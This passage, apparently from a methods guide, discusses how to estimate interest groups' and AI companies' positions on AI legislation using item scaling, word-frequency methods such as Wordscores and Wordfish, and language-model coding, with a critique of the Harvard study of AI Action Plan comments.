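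Crosson and colleagues describe their scores as revealed preferences, but the scores are based on public positions, which groups may take for reasons unrelated to the bill. In *Counterproductive interest group polarization*, an interview with Crosson, Grossmann summarises Crosson's finding that groups increasingly take positions outside their expertise to help unite a party's coalition. A labour union's score on a scale of AI bills might therefore reflect its loyalty to allies as much as its view of model audits.

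### Why a handful of laboratories is not enough

When five AI companies are placed on a line, a yes-or-no item can divide them in four places. Two of these divisions separate a single company from the other four, which shows that the company is unusual but little else. If the companies answered consistently, even a hundred items at the other two divisions would only sort them into groups of two, one and two.

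The actual record contains even less information. In the two lists of company positions compared earlier, OpenAI, Google and Meta take the same side on federal preemption and the EU AI Act, so neither item separates them. Only Anthropic takes the other side on preemption. A scaling program would still produce five scores, but the distances between them would come mostly from the program's assumptions.

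The companies can be scaled alongside many other stakeholders, whose answers determine the difficulty and discrimination of each item. The California register for SB 53 has 65 names, and a natural place to look for more stakeholders would be the dataset by Hall, Basseches and colleagues, which contains over 13 million positions that interest groups stated on state legislation. Each company still needs enough positions of its own, so for most AI developers a table will remain more useful than a scale for some time.

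### Whether one dimension is enough

Stakeholders' positions may not fit on the single scale of strictness used in the invented table. A group can favour tough duties on large developers but object to any duty that would stop people from publishing model weights. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which raised concerns about SB 1047, may be close to that position. Others may want strict rules, but only from Congress. Stakeholders could divide differently over innovation versus protection, openness versus control, and federal versus state authority.

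The invented developer and foundation show how to detect a second dimension. The developer supports audits and opposes leaving state laws in place, and the foundation does the reverse. The advocacy and consumer groups support both, and the trade association opposes both. These five stakeholders can't be ordered on a line so that one cut separates supporters from opponents on audits and another does so on state laws. One such clash could be a coding mistake. But if all the items about who should regulate split stakeholders like the state-law item, and all the items about what to regulate split them like the audit item, there are two dimensions.

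Research on Congress gives some reason to expect this. McAlister and colleagues found five dimensions among interest groups and legislators. Two resemble the usual left-right divide, one for each chamber, and the others concern agriculture, conservation versus development, and industry versus individual rights. On the last, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce is at one end, while the American Civil Liberties Union is near the conservative Heritage Foundation at the other. The bills that divide groups most sharply on this dimension include the Stop Online Piracy Act and two cybersecurity bills, so it is the most likely of the five to matter for AI.

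*Multiple correspondence analysis* is a simpler way to look for dimensions. It gives each item one column for support and one for its absence, and measures how far each actor's pattern of answers departs from what chance would produce. It then finds the line that captures as much of these differences as possible, and repeats this for whatever differences remain. *Scaling policy preferences from negotiation position networks in the Council* (Häge, 2014) applied the method to national governments' positions on 29 EU legislative proposals. Häge kept the dimensions that explained more than the average share of the variation, which left a single dimension for more than half of the proposals.

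For a directive on air quality, the first dimension explained about 75% of the variation, above the 21% threshold. It ran from governments that wanted weak or late pollution targets to those that wanted ambitious ones. The second dimension fell below the threshold, and its items made no sense together because demands for stricter and weaker standards were at the same end. Checking whether the items make sense together is worth copying, because a report should not include a dimension nobody can describe.

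Häge's ranking of governments on that directive correlated at 0.88 with a ranking from hand-coded documents and at 0.74 with one from expert interviews. The second figure is weaker support than it appears, because Häge had used the same EU documents to fill in six missing expert values and correct two others. Häge also counted governments that the documents did not mention as content with the current text. That is reasonable when officials record objections at a meeting, but it does not transfer to AI policy. A university that never commented on SB 53 has not thereby accepted it, so it should be counted neither for nor against the bill.

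Positions can also fit a single line poorly because organizations at opposite ends oppose the same measure for different reasons. EPIC joined in urging OpenAI to withdraw its ballot measure on children and chatbots, partly because the measure would limit families' ability to sue. A company that found the same measure too burdensome would also be coded "against". Standard item response models assume that support only rises or only falls along the scale, so they would treat the shared answer as evidence that the two hold similar positions. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery's *Ends Against the Middle* (2023) instead uses an *unfolding model*, in which support peaks at some point on the line and declines in both directions. It needs one extra parameter per item and gives nearly the same scores as the standard model when the two ends do not oppose an item together. Lei and Rodriguez (2026) warn that adding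 dimensions often fails to fix this kind of misfit and makes the result harder to interpret.

If coders record what would change a stakeholder's position, the researcher can later split "against" into "too weak" and "too strict" and score them as opposites.

### Stating uncertainty

Lowe and colleagues give the standard error of the log ratio as √(1/(for + 0.5) + 1/(against + 0.5)). The 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The invented consumer group, with five positions for and one against, scores 1.30 with an interval from −0.51 to 3.10. With 50 statements for and 10 against, the interval would be 0.91 to 2.24. This approximation suits totals of about ten or more statements. For smaller counts, Lowe and colleagues recommend repeatedly resampling the statements and recomputing the score. Either method will give too narrow an interval if it treats sixty sentences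 from one letter as independent evidence.

Item response models also produce intervals. The institute's interval, −1.96 to 1.96, is the same as the prior's. The developer scores 0.11 and the foundation −0.38, but their intervals are wide enough that the chance the developer is stricter is only about 73%. Even that figure assumes the items' difficulty and discrimination are known exactly.

These intervals don't account for coding mistakes or arbitrary choices of items. To check how much those affect the scores, the researcher can recompute them with the other coder's codes, without the inferred positions, and with one item left out at a time. The developer's average is higher than the foundation's, 0.60 to 0.40, without the state-law item, but the foundation's is higher by the same margin without the audit item. A ranking that reverses when a single item is dropped should be reported as a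 tie.

### Comparing scales over time

Legislators drop some proposals and introduce others, so the items in 2024 and 2026 will differ. Suppose the invented developer never changes its position, but the debate moves from liability and release approval to safety plans and audits. The developer's expected average would rise from 0.22 to 0.65. A chart of averages would make the company look more supportive of regulation, when the proposals had only become milder.

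To separate the two, a researcher needs an item that appears in both years or a set of stakeholders whose positions probably did not change. *Bridge Ideal Points* (Bailey 2021) compares Supreme Court justices, presidents and members of Congress from 1950 to 2020 using positions that people in one institution took on questions before another, including 42,415 that members of Congress took on Supreme Court cases. In AI policy, a group that commented on both SB 1047 and SB 53 could serve as a bridge if it had not changed its mind in between. *Polarizing Pluralism* describes a shift towards partisanship among interest groups, so they cannot as a whole be treated as constant.

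Repeated items can also change meaning when a law passes. On the 0 to 100 scale used earlier, a stakeholder that wants a strictness of 50 supports a bill at 80 when the alternative is no law. If a state law at 40 is already in force, the same stakeholder opposes the bill, because 40 is closer to 50 than 80 is. Its code changes from 1 to 0 even though its preference hasn't changed. Before using an item such as mandatory incident reporting as a bridge, a researcher should check which laws already required it at each date. California's requirement took effect in January 2026, so a company's answers before and after that month may not be comparable.

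A stakeholder whose position may have changed can have a separate row for each period, as Gara does for parties whose character changed. OpenAI in 2023 and OpenAI in 2026 would then be two actors, and the model could estimate how far apart they are. The result should be reported with the items and stakeholders that link the two years, because the estimated movement depends on them.

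## Estimating positions from word frequencies

Political scientists developed two methods for party manifestos that estimate positions from word counts, so nobody has to read and code every statement first. Both assume that people who want different things use different words. In letters about an AI bill, for example, opponents might use "innovation" and "patchwork" more often, and supporters might favor "harm" and "whistleblower". If the pattern is strong enough, a program can place a thousand letters on a scale in minutes, without a codebook. Both methods ignore word order, so they can't distinguish "the bill prevents harm" from "harm prevents the bill".

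### Wordscores

*Extracting Policy Positions from Political Texts Using Words as Data* (Laver, Benoit and Garry, 2003) introduced Wordscores. The researcher chooses a few *reference texts* and assigns each a position on the scale, usually from another source such as a survey of experts. The program uses these texts to score every word, then uses those scores to place new texts.

Suppose we have two reference letters on an AI bill, a lax one scored −1 and a strict one scored +1. The counts below are invented, and those for the reference letters are per 1,000 words.

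| Word | Lax letter (−1) | Strict letter (+1) | Word score | Uses in a new letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| innovation | 9 | 1 | −0.8 | 2 |
| patchwork | 6 | 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| safety | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| harm | 1 | 4 | 0.6 | 4 |
| whistleblower | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Someone who finds the word "patchwork" in one of the two reference letters has a 6/8 chance of reading the lax one and a 2/8 chance of reading the strict one. The word's score is the average of the two letters' positions, weighted by those chances: 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 = −0.5. The new letter's score is the average over its 20 scored words, 1.8 / 20 = 0.09, which is slightly on the strict side.

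Laver and colleagues also calculate a standard error from how widely the word scores in a text vary. Here it is 0.11, so the interval two standard errors either side of the letter's score runs from −0.13 to 0.31. This includes zero, so twenty words are too few to show which side the letter is on.

The word "safety" accounts for half of the scored words in the new letter and only pulls the score towards zero. Without it the score would be 0.18. In real letters, words such as "the" and "developer" have the same effect, so the raw scores of new texts bunch together in the middle. Laver and colleagues therefore stretch the new scores until they are as spread out as the reference scores. If the only other new letter has a raw score of −0.20, stretching moves the two letters to about 0.9 and −1.1. They are then as far apart as the two reference letters, although their raw scores differ by only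 0.29.

A text's stretched score therefore depends on which other texts the researcher scores with it. *Validating Wordscores* (Bruinsma and Gemenis, 2019) repeated the original test of the method and found that a researcher could manipulate its agreement with expert surveys by adding or removing manifestos. Laver and colleagues recommend always reporting the raw scores too.

"Extracting Policy Positions from Political Texts Using Words as Data" (Laver, Benoit and Garry, 2003) recommends choosing reference texts whose positions the researcher is confident of. The texts should also cover both ends of the scale, contain many different words and use the same kind of language as the texts being scored. The paper's own test used the British parties' 1992 manifestos to score their 1997 ones. British manifestos are between 10,000 and 30,000 words long.

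Reference texts are harder to choose when the documents are letters on an AI bill. The California Chamber of Commerce's letters against SB 1047 would be a natural choice for the lax end of the scale because their position is clear. But a trade association's letter repeatedly mentions its members, so the method would treat "members" as a sign of a lax position. An association that supported the bill would then score as lax partly because it is an association.

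### Wordfish

Slapin and Proksch (2008), in *A Scaling Model for Estimating Time‐Series Party Positions from Texts*, proposed a method that needs no reference texts. They called it Wordfish, after the Poisson distribution that it uses (*poisson* is French for fish). This distribution describes how often something happens when it happens at a known average rate. For word *j* in text *i*, the model is

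count*ᵢⱼ* ~ Poisson(*λᵢⱼ*), with log *λᵢⱼ* = *αᵢ* + *ψⱼ* + *βⱼωᵢ*

The text effect *α* accounts for length. A letter twice as long as another has an *α* higher by log 2, or about 0.69, so length alone doesn't push it towards either end of the line. The word effect *ψ* accounts for words that are common in every text, as "developer" would be in letters about an AI bill. The weight *β* measures how strongly a word separates the two ends of the line, and *ω* is the text's position on it.

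Suppose "liability" has a *ψ* of 1 and a *β* of 0.7, and all the letters have the same length, with an *α* of 0. The model expects about 2.7 uses of the word in a letter at position 0, 5.5 at position 1 and 1.3 at position −1. A word with a *β* of 0 is equally common at every position, so its frequency doesn't help estimate position. The model resembles item response theory, with words in place of policy items and *β* as the discrimination parameter.

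The program uses only the word counts. It starts from a rough guess at the weights and positions, then adjusts all the terms until the fit stops improving. Many combinations of *β* and *ω* fit equally well, so researchers usually fix the positions to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. As a result, letters that nearly agree get the same spread as letters that sharply disagree, and scores from different consultations can't be compared.

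The researcher also has to decide which end of the Wordfish scale is the strict one, and the scale may not measure strictness at all. Wordfish finds whatever difference between texts best explains the word counts. If record labels and cloud companies answer the same consultation on AI, the main difference may be whether they write about copyright.

### The dispute over lobbying documents

Klüver (2009) proposed using these methods to measure the influence of interest groups in the European Union by comparing each group's position with the final policy. This requires a position for every group, and coding them all by hand is slow. In a case study, Klüver compared hand coding, Wordscores and Wordfish and found that their results correlated highly. The word counts are available as an open dataset, so others can rerun the analysis. Its documentation, conjugateprior's *Interest Groups and the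 European Commission*, describes submissions on a 2007 proposal to cut carbon dioxide emissions and the Commission's own text before and after it heard from the groups.

Scholars disagree about how well Klüver's Wordscores estimates matched hand coding. In a review of earlier tests of the method, Bruinsma and Gemenis wrote that the two correlated only "very moderately."

Bunea and Ibenskas (2015), in *Quantitative text analysis and the study of EU lobbying and interest groups*, also studied carbon dioxide, using submissions to a consultation on emissions from cars. They found relatively limited correspondence between automated estimates and qualitative coding. The estimates were meant to show how successful the groups' lobbying had been, and the two methods led to different findings on that question.

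They attributed this to lobbying documents being poorly suited to the method. It works best on texts that similar authors wrote for the same purpose in the same terminology, but companies, campaign groups and governments, which all respond to consultations, write quite differently. Bunea also objected, in the conference paper *To Wordfish or Not*, that researchers preparing the texts discard substantive information, drop some submissions and artificially lengthen others to suit the software. Bunea and Ibenskas added in *Estimating interest groups' policy positions through content analysis* that removing uninformative words, numbers and figures can be labour-intensive, so the method takes more work than it seems to.

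Klüver (2015) replied in *The promises of quantitative text analysis in interest group research* that researchers can use the method successfully despite these objections. Aizenberg (2020) summarises the argument in an encyclopedia entry, *Text as Data in Interest Group Research*. Klüver accepted that ignoring context is a simplifying assumption but argued that a simplified model can still give valid results. Researchers should check these results against hand coding, other automated methods and outside evidence.

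This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it weakens the original case study as a reason to trust Wordfish elsewhere. If every new consultation needs its own check, a high correlation in one does not justify skipping the check in the next. Trust in Wordfish should then depend on how often the check comes out well.

### 151 submissions and 46 runs

*Poisson Scaling of Interest Group Positions from Text in EU Consultations* (Egerod, 2016) covers 151 submissions to three consultations on financial regulation: 48 on penalties for breaking financial rules, 45 on venture capital funds and 58 on compensation for investors. Egerod hand-coded each statement as asking for more regulation or less, and combined the codes using the log ratio that Lowe and colleagues proposed for manifestos.

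Egerod then ran Wordfish 46 times on different subsets of the documents, with and without *stop words* (very common words such as "the" and "of"), and compared Wordfish's ordering of the groups with the ordering from hand coding each time. The rank correlations ranged from −0.34 to 0.87 and averaged 0.28, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

When Egerod included every document, the correlation was negative but not significant for the penalties and venture capital consultations, and just above 0.45 for investor compensation. As Egerod removed documents a few at a time, keeping those from the most common type of author, the first two correlations rose almost steadily, peaking at 0.87 for penalties and 0.70 for venture capital. For investor compensation, removing documents at random made the result worse, but dropping submissions under 800 words raised the correlation above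 0.5.

These peaks are less encouraging than they look, because a researcher would need to have already hand-coded the documents to know which subset gave the best match. Some subsets were also small, with as few as 12 documents, and the highest of many correlations from small, overlapping subsets will be partly luck. The results for the full collections are the relevant ones for someone who wants to place everyone who answered a consultation.

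Egerod ran a regression across the runs and found that, with other factors held constant, Wordfish did better when the documents were more numerous, longer and more similar to each other. The number of different types of organisation made no detectable difference, which counts against one of Bunea and Ibenskas's explanations. Egerod suggests excluding texts under 1,000 words, keeping the average above roughly 1,500, and removing stop words. All three consultations fell below that average, at 804, 1,313 and 691 words. The cut-offs are uncertain because the relationships differed between the three consultations and all 46 runs reuse the same documents.

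Even in the best run for each consultation, Wordfish's estimates differed significantly from the hand coding for two organisations. In the venture capital consultation, one of the two was the Commission. That error matters especially because the study was about whether the Commission moved towards the lobbyists.

Egerod also simulated how such errors affect research on influence. In the simulation, one factor made groups more influential and another made them less so. When Egerod replaced true influence with a measure containing errors, the estimated effects of both factors shrank towards zero. A larger sample didn't prevent this. Some of the shrinkage follows from the set-up, because Egerod built the measure by multiplying true influence by numbers below one and adding noise. Even so, a study that uses Wordfish to test whether rich companies get their way more often than charities could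 find no difference when there is one.

### What goes wrong in lobbying texts

Length is the easiest cause to test. *Computers, coders, and voters* (Hjorth, Klemmensen et al., 2015) estimated party positions from German manifestos averaging 10,306 words and Danish ones averaging 1,232, then compared the estimates with expert ratings, voters' views and hand coding. Wordfish had average rank correlations with these benchmarks of 0.7 to 0.8 in Germany but only 0.1 to 0.2 in Denmark. Wordscores had correlations of 0.7 to 0.8 in both countries.

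Hjorth and colleagues then cut the German manifestos to about the Danish length by sampling words at random. This removed around half of Wordfish's advantage on the German manifestos. They attribute the rest to the German parties' more ideologically charged vocabulary. Lobbying letters tend to have both problems, since they are short like the Danish manifestos and less ideological in wording than the German ones. A two-page letter, the shortest that the University of Washington study kept, usually has fewer than Egerod's 1,000 words.

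Bruinsma and Gemenis, however, applied Wordscores to the European election manifestos of 117 parties in 23 countries and found that its estimates correlated poorly with expert judgements. They consider rank correlations too lenient a test for a method meant to measure distances between positions. They deliberately kept short pamphlets in their collection because researchers usually work with collections that include them.

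Authors also write about different things. Egerod found that the Bulgarian Association of Asset Management Companies had spent most of its submission describing how Bulgaria applied the existing compensation rules and said little about the new proposal, and Wordfish misplaced it. Wordfish would similarly misplace a university that answered an AI consultation with four pages on its own research and one sentence in favour of audits. A human coder would record that sentence as the university's position, but it would barely affect the word counts.

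Authors who address a proposal borrow its vocabulary. Anyone who comments on SB 53 has to write "frontier developer", "critical safety incident" and "transparency report", whether they support or oppose the bill. *Innovative Computational Methods for Interest Group Research* (2025), an ECPR conference panel on lobbying research, states that in technical language of this kind, authors convey their position through phrasing more than through choice of words. It adds that researchers who study influence have often gone back to coding by hand.

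Supporters and opponents of a bill share non-technical words too. Supporters write that AI models pose a risk, and opponents write that the bill puts innovation at risk. In the invented example above, a company complaining that a bill would "harm" start-ups would get a strict score for that word. Similarly, Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 contains the word "patchwork", which would move its score towards the lax end.

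Word-frequency methods are worst at measuring conditional positions. Removing stop words helped in Egerod's tests, but standard stop-word lists include "not" and "if", so this step also removes the difference between "we support" and "we do not support". Keeping those words would not help much, because neither method records which verb a "not" belongs to. A letter that says "oppose unless amended" may also make the same requests as one that says "support if amended", and the two phrases differ by only two words.

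European Union consultations also draw responses in several languages. Wordfish treats the German word *Haftung* and the English "liability" as unrelated, so the main dimension it estimates from a mixed collection would probably separate German texts from English ones. Using only the English texts excludes many national associations and small groups. Machine translation keeps these groups but may turn two terms that authors chose deliberately into the same English word.

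### The AI Act and when to count words

Loehr's (2022) master's thesis at Lund University, *Language at the Heart of Lobbying Dynamics*, applied computer-assisted content analysis to the public consultation that preceded the AI Act. Loehr found that the smaller coalition of civil society groups had more success than anticipated. Loehr also argues that using algorithms avoids the bias of interviewing lobbyists and officials about their own influence.

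That is an advantage, since lobbyists have reasons to exaggerate and officials have reasons to do the opposite. But researchers still choose which submissions to include and how to clean them, and Egerod's results show that the choice of documents can matter a lot. In Bunea and Ibenskas's comparison, findings about lobbying success changed with the method. Loehr's finding on civil society is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to check against a hand-coded sample. Even if it holds, civil society groups may have succeeded because the Commission already agreed with them.

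The closed questions in the Commission's 2020 consultation on its AI White Paper allow a different, easy check. A researcher could build a simple scale from the answers and see whether word counts from the same respondents' position papers rank them similarly. If they don't, there is no reason to trust the word counts for groups that sent only a paper.

Word-based scaling is most likely to work on a large set of long texts in one language that all address one clear dispute. The US telecommunications agency's 2024 docket on models with downloadable weights is a better candidate than letters on a California bill, because most commenters addressed the same question of whether openness does more good than harm. However, at most about a quarter of its comments came from organisations, and some of those will be too short to scale.

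Hjorth and colleagues recommend Wordscores if the researcher already knows the positions of some authors, and Wordfish only if no such information exists and the texts are long and polarised. With either method, the researcher should first hand-code a random sample, and fix the rules for excluding documents before looking at any correlation. With 50 coded documents, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.8, which is precise enough to tell a useful scale from a useless one.

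Wordfish is also useful for exploring a collection before anyone writes a codebook. The researcher reads the words with the largest positive and negative weights. If one end has "copyright", "artists" and "licensing" and the other has "cloud" and "procurement", the scale separates topics, and the researcher needs to split the collection before estimating positions. The check takes little time, and in Hjorth and colleagues' tests, Wordfish took about 15 minutes on the German manifestos and Wordscores a fraction of a second.

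A team that has already coded its documents can run the same kind of model on the codes. Däubler and Benoit did this with a variant of Wordfish, replacing word counts with counts of the policy categories that human coders had assigned to each manifesto. A category such as "asks for mandatory audits" can capture the negations and conditions that word counts lose, but a person or a program that can interpret sentences has to assign it.

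## Coding and scaling with language models

Unlike a word count, a language model can recognise "oppose unless amended" as a conditional position, and it can apply one codebook to thousands of letters. But a model that misapplies the codebook will still produce a complete table that looks as orderly as a correct one, so most of the researcher's work goes into checking the coding.

### A procedure for coding

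1. Give the model the same codebook as the human coders, including the exclusions and examples.
2. Ask for one code per item per document, together with the words that support it, and allow "no position" as an answer.
3. Have a program search the document for each quotation, and set aside any code whose quotation isn't there.
4. Have people code a random sample without seeing the model's answers, and compare the two, item by item.
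5. If they agree well enough, let the model code the rest, then check a fresh random sample by hand.

Lupo, Magnusson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Human-Level Text Coding with LLMs*, tested GPT-3 on 350 sentences about the role of fathers from Swedish parliamentary documents, which three political scientists had coded independently. GPT-3 did badly when given only a list of labels, but with long definitions and 15 coded examples it agreed with the three coders about as well as they agreed with each other, which was not very well. A model that matches human coders on a vague item is only as reliable as they are, so the researcher should clarify the item first.

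The quotation check in step 3 catches invented evidence but not misread evidence, such as Anthropic's "patchwork" remark offered as support for preemption.

A second model can catch many of the first model's errors, but it can also reject much of its good work. *Stakeholder Suite* (Chenene, Rouhier and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that the French energy company ENGIE uses to map who argues what about its projects. One model writes one-sentence arguments with links to their source paragraphs, and another judges whether the sources support them. On 739 test arguments, the checker caught 75% of the bad ones but also rejected 55% of the good ones, so a person would still have to read what it rejected.

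The same system shows why step 4 should compare codes category by category. Chenene and colleagues had three annotators label 350 arguments as for, against or neutral towards one project. For arguments that the system attributed to a particular stakeholder, the model's average F1 score was 0.77, close to an estimate of 0.81 for people on a similar task. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a coder misses cases and when it includes wrong ones.) But the model found 93% of the arguments against and only 60% of those in favour, so a map built from its codes would make projects look less popular than they are.

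### Asking for a score and averaging

A researcher who wants a scale can ask the model for scores directly. Le Mens and Gallego (2024), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, split a document into sentences and asked a model where each one stood between 0, "Extremely left", and 100, "Extremely right". The model could answer "NA" if a sentence had no political content. The document's position is the average of the numeric answers. They compared the results with four benchmarks:

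| Texts | Benchmark |
|---|---|
| 899 posts by members of Congress | Average ratings by online workers |
| 100 posts by each of 98 senators | The senators' votes |
| 18 British party manifestos | Sentence-by-sentence coding by political scientists |
| 36 speeches on state subsidies in the European Parliament, in ten languages | Online workers' coding of official translations |

With the best models, the correlations exceeded 0.90. A scale can produce a high correlation just by separating Democrats from Republicans, so Le Mens and Gallego also checked the order within each party and found good agreement there too. On single posts, the best models were as accurate as the average of about four human raters. Scoring 900 posts cost $1.50 with GPT-4, the most expensive model, and £1,626 with human raters.

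These models date from 2023 and 2024, but Corti and Siraj (2026), in *How Green Is Your Manifesto?*, repeated the method with GPT-4o and two models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on manifestos for the 2024 European elections. For the 25 parties that an expert survey also covered, the models' average ranking correlated with the experts' at 0.82 on environmental protection and 0.86 on climate change.

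The models ranked the parties more accurately than they scored them. On a scale from 0 to 5, they placed parties 0.74 points greener than the experts did on the environment and 0.83 points greener on climate. Corti and Siraj attribute this mainly to manifestos promising more than parties deliver. That can't be the whole explanation, because all three models read the same sentences, yet the gap on the environment was 0.48 points for Claude and 0.87 for the other two. Similarly, a score of 3.5 for a company's support of strict AI law would mean little on its own, though the company's rank among others might be informative.

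The models also differed in which sentences they classified as relevant. GPT-4o scored about 4% of them, while Claude scored 23% and Gemini 25%. The method averages only scored sentences, so if a model skips most of the text, a party's position can be based on just a few sentences.

Small language models can do much worse than classifiers trained on hand-coded texts. In *Comparing Architectures for Supervised Political Scaling*, Golub and Padó (2026) used one simple prompt to have Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters, label each sentence in 147 manifestos. The resulting rankings correlated with hand coding at 0.67 on a left–right scale and 0.53 on a cultural one, compared with 0.88 and 0.83 for classifiers they trained on 1,005 hand-coded manifestos. Golub and Padó acknowledge that a better prompt might have narrowed the gap. AI policy has no comparable hand-coded collection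 to train on, so a researcher who chooses a small model to save money needs to test it first.

Scores also cluster on a few numbers. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate the negativity of campaign advertisements from 1 to 9, and one large model answered 1 or 8 for most of them. They tested two remedies. The first averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If the model puts 60% on 8 and 40% on 5, the score is 6.8 instead of 8. The second asks the model which of two texts is more extreme and calculates scores from each text's wins and losses. Both gave better measurements than taking the model's first answer, and the weighted average did best. A smaller model trained on as few as 1,000 human comparisons could match or beat either method.

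Averaging sentence scores suits manifestos better than lobbying letters, because background sentences can outweigh a single request, as they do in word counts. One request among eleven scored sentences gets one eleventh of the weight. A researcher can reduce the problem by first asking the model to pick out the sentences that request something on a given item, then scoring only those.

### Several models as several raters

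Researchers can combine scores from several language models, much as expert surveys combine the judgments of several experts. Gara had nine models from eight laboratories independently place Middle Eastern parties on axes from −10 to +10 and published the median. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between the models, was 0.86, or 0.87 if only the order of the scores counts.

Gara also tested how much the written definitions mattered by having two of the models score the same cases with and without them. The definitions moved scores by 1.8 points on average and narrowed the mean gap between the two models from 2.81 points to 2.50. A larger test with eight models found a similar effect. Anyone using a codebook with a model can repeat this test. If adding a definition moves the scores but doesn't bring the models closer together, the definition is probably confusing the models.

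The largest disagreement concerned Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the group that overthrew the Syrian government and then formed a new one. Five models scored its stance towards the regime −9 or −10, and four scored it +7 or +8. They agreed on the facts but differed on which regime the question was about. In AI policy, models could split in the same way over whether a group supports the FRONTIER Act if one scores its position on the July text and another on the November text. A median would hide the cause, so the researcher should examine the cases where models disagree most before combining their scores.

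Agreement between language models is weak evidence that they are right, because their makers trained them on overlapping data and they can all make the same mistake. In *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026), commercial models rated 12,000 political news articles, balanced across left, right and centre. Most of the models largely agreed with each other, but all of the closed models chose "centre" too often. Disagreement is a useful warning of error. Corti and Siraj found that their three models disagreed more on the parties they placed badly, although the link was modest, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.43.

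Gara's models mostly scored parties from memory. When one of them scored 117 cases again from cited documents, its scores changed by 3.7 points on average, whereas switching to another model typically changed them by about two. Without a document, a model asked for OpenAI's position on licensing might average the company's 2023 testimony with its later objections. Researchers should therefore give the model a dated text to code.

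In Gara's first release, the import also attached 154 of GPT's 961 ratings to the wrong parties because GPT had returned them with the wrong identifiers. A program should check that each returned row matches a row in the original list before anyone calculates agreement.

### The 10,068 comments on the AI Action Plan

The best-documented use of a language model on AI policy statements is in *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), from the Harvard Kennedy School. In February 2025 the White House asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan, and in April it published 10,068 responses. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka had a model sort them by type of submitter and by "worldview", and also read 45 of them closely.

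The six worldviews came from the team's earlier work. Accelerationists want fast AI development with little regulation. Responsible AI advocates stress fairness and transparency, and open AI innovators support open models and data. Safety advocates worry about catastrophic risks. The public interest AI worldview covers rights and equity, and national security hawks treat AI as a strategic asset. The model gave each comment a primary and a secondary worldview because many comments mixed several.

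The team first compared OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models' labels matched for about 99% of submitter types and about 85% of worldviews, and the team chose Gemini because it was much cheaper. The team then added rules and counterexamples to the prompt for the categories that overlapped, but does not report repeating the comparison. Gemini discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague. The team corrected a few codes by hand, such as moving a Microsoft engineer's personal comment out of "Big Tech".

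That left 16 comments from Big Tech, 249 from Small Tech, which includes venture capital firms, and 9,318 from "civil society". Each comment had two worldview labels, except for 463 civil society comments with no valid second label, for a total of 18,703 labels.

Carvão and colleagues found that the industry wanted American leadership and light regulation, but that companies' positions differed. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon leaned accelerationist, while Microsoft, IBM and Intel emphasised trust and voluntary standards. Venture capital firms were the most hostile to regulation. Anthropic, unusually, asked for mandatory safety testing if there is evidence that models pose critical national security risks. Many companies and investors wanted federal preemption of state laws, whereas civil society groups tended to welcome state experiments and asked for bias audits and legal redress. Almost all Big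 Tech companies wanted investment in energy, computing and skills.

The counts of worldviews in each group depend on Gemini's codes, but the findings about named organisations don't, because they come from the 45 submissions the team read.

### Auditing the published prompt

Carvão and colleagues printed their full prompt and released the coded data, so anyone can look for problems. One small problem is that the prompt lists "containment" as a typical phrase of both safety advocates and national security hawks, although safety advocates usually mean containing an AI system and hawks usually mean containing a rival country. The prompt does include a warning against relying on key phrases alone.

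Under a later, more important rule, the model must classify a comment as National Security Hawk if it emphasises American leadership in international competition, including any framing about a global AI race. Suppose one comment says that America will lose the race unless Congress stops the states from regulating AI, and another says it will lose unless Congress requires outside audits. Both get the hawk label. The rule also bars the second from being labelled "responsible AI" unless it clearly focuses on fairness or ethics. That leaves only one label that could show that the two comments ask for opposite things.

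The rule probably applied to many comments, because the White House had asked for help with a plan to strengthen American AI leadership, and people who answer a request tend to borrow its language. The number of hawks may therefore partly reflect the wording of the request. The term "export controls" creates a similar problem, since the prompt lists it as a sign of a hawk whether the writer wants more controls or fewer. The team reports that Anthropic asked for stricter controls and Meta opposed controls on open models, yet it discusses both under this heading.

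The prompt classifies individuals, universities, governments, all trade associations, and large companies outside the technology sector, such as JPMorgan and Pepsi, as civil society. The category therefore includes both the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and a musician worried about copyright. It accounts for 97% of the coded comments, so its average mostly reflects its most numerous commenters. Including business groups also makes civil society look more like industry. The "Big Tech" list includes Uber and Lockheed Martin but not Nvidia or Apple, which would count as Small Tech if they had commented.

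None of the six worldviews fits someone who wants AI development to stop. Some of the 463 comments without a second label called for that, while others asked for stricter regulation or stronger legal protections. A dominant complaint among them was that AI companies' use of copyrighted work is theft. The filter removed other hostile comments, including one that called AI "a huckster scam". Carvão and colleagues wanted comments with constructive suggestions, so the filter was reasonable for their purpose. A study of positions would need to keep such comments and give them a category, since wanting AI development to stop is also a position.

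Gemini could also use the file name to identify the submitter, so it may have coded some well-known organisations partly by reputation. Corti and Siraj's models could have done the same, since each batch of sentences came with the party's name and an instruction to ignore it. Corti and Siraj plan to repeat the test without the names.

High agreement between GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini would not reveal any of these problems, because both models followed the same instructions. If a rule puts the Chamber of Commerce in civil society, both will put it there. The 99% agreement is also less impressive than it looks because nearly all the comments fall into one category, though kappa would still be about 0.8 if the compared comments had the same mix of groups. The models disagreed on about 15% of the worldviews, and the team reports no hand-coded random sample that would show which model was right.

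Even very accurate coding can leave a small group with a high share of misclassified comments. If Gemini had wrongly placed 1% of the civil society comments in Small Tech, those 93 comments would make up more than a third of the Small Tech group.

### How small errors create a difference between groups

Researchers usually code comments to compare groups, and average accuracy is a poor guide to whether the comparison is right. In an invented example, 1,000 companies and 1,000 advocacy groups comment on a bill, and 40% of each ask for mandatory audits. A language model coding the comments often misses support from companies because they hedge. It also wrongly counts some advocacy groups as supporters because they often write about accountability.

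| | Companies | Advocacy groups |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that ask for audits | 400 | 400 |
| Of these, the model misses | 80 | 20 |
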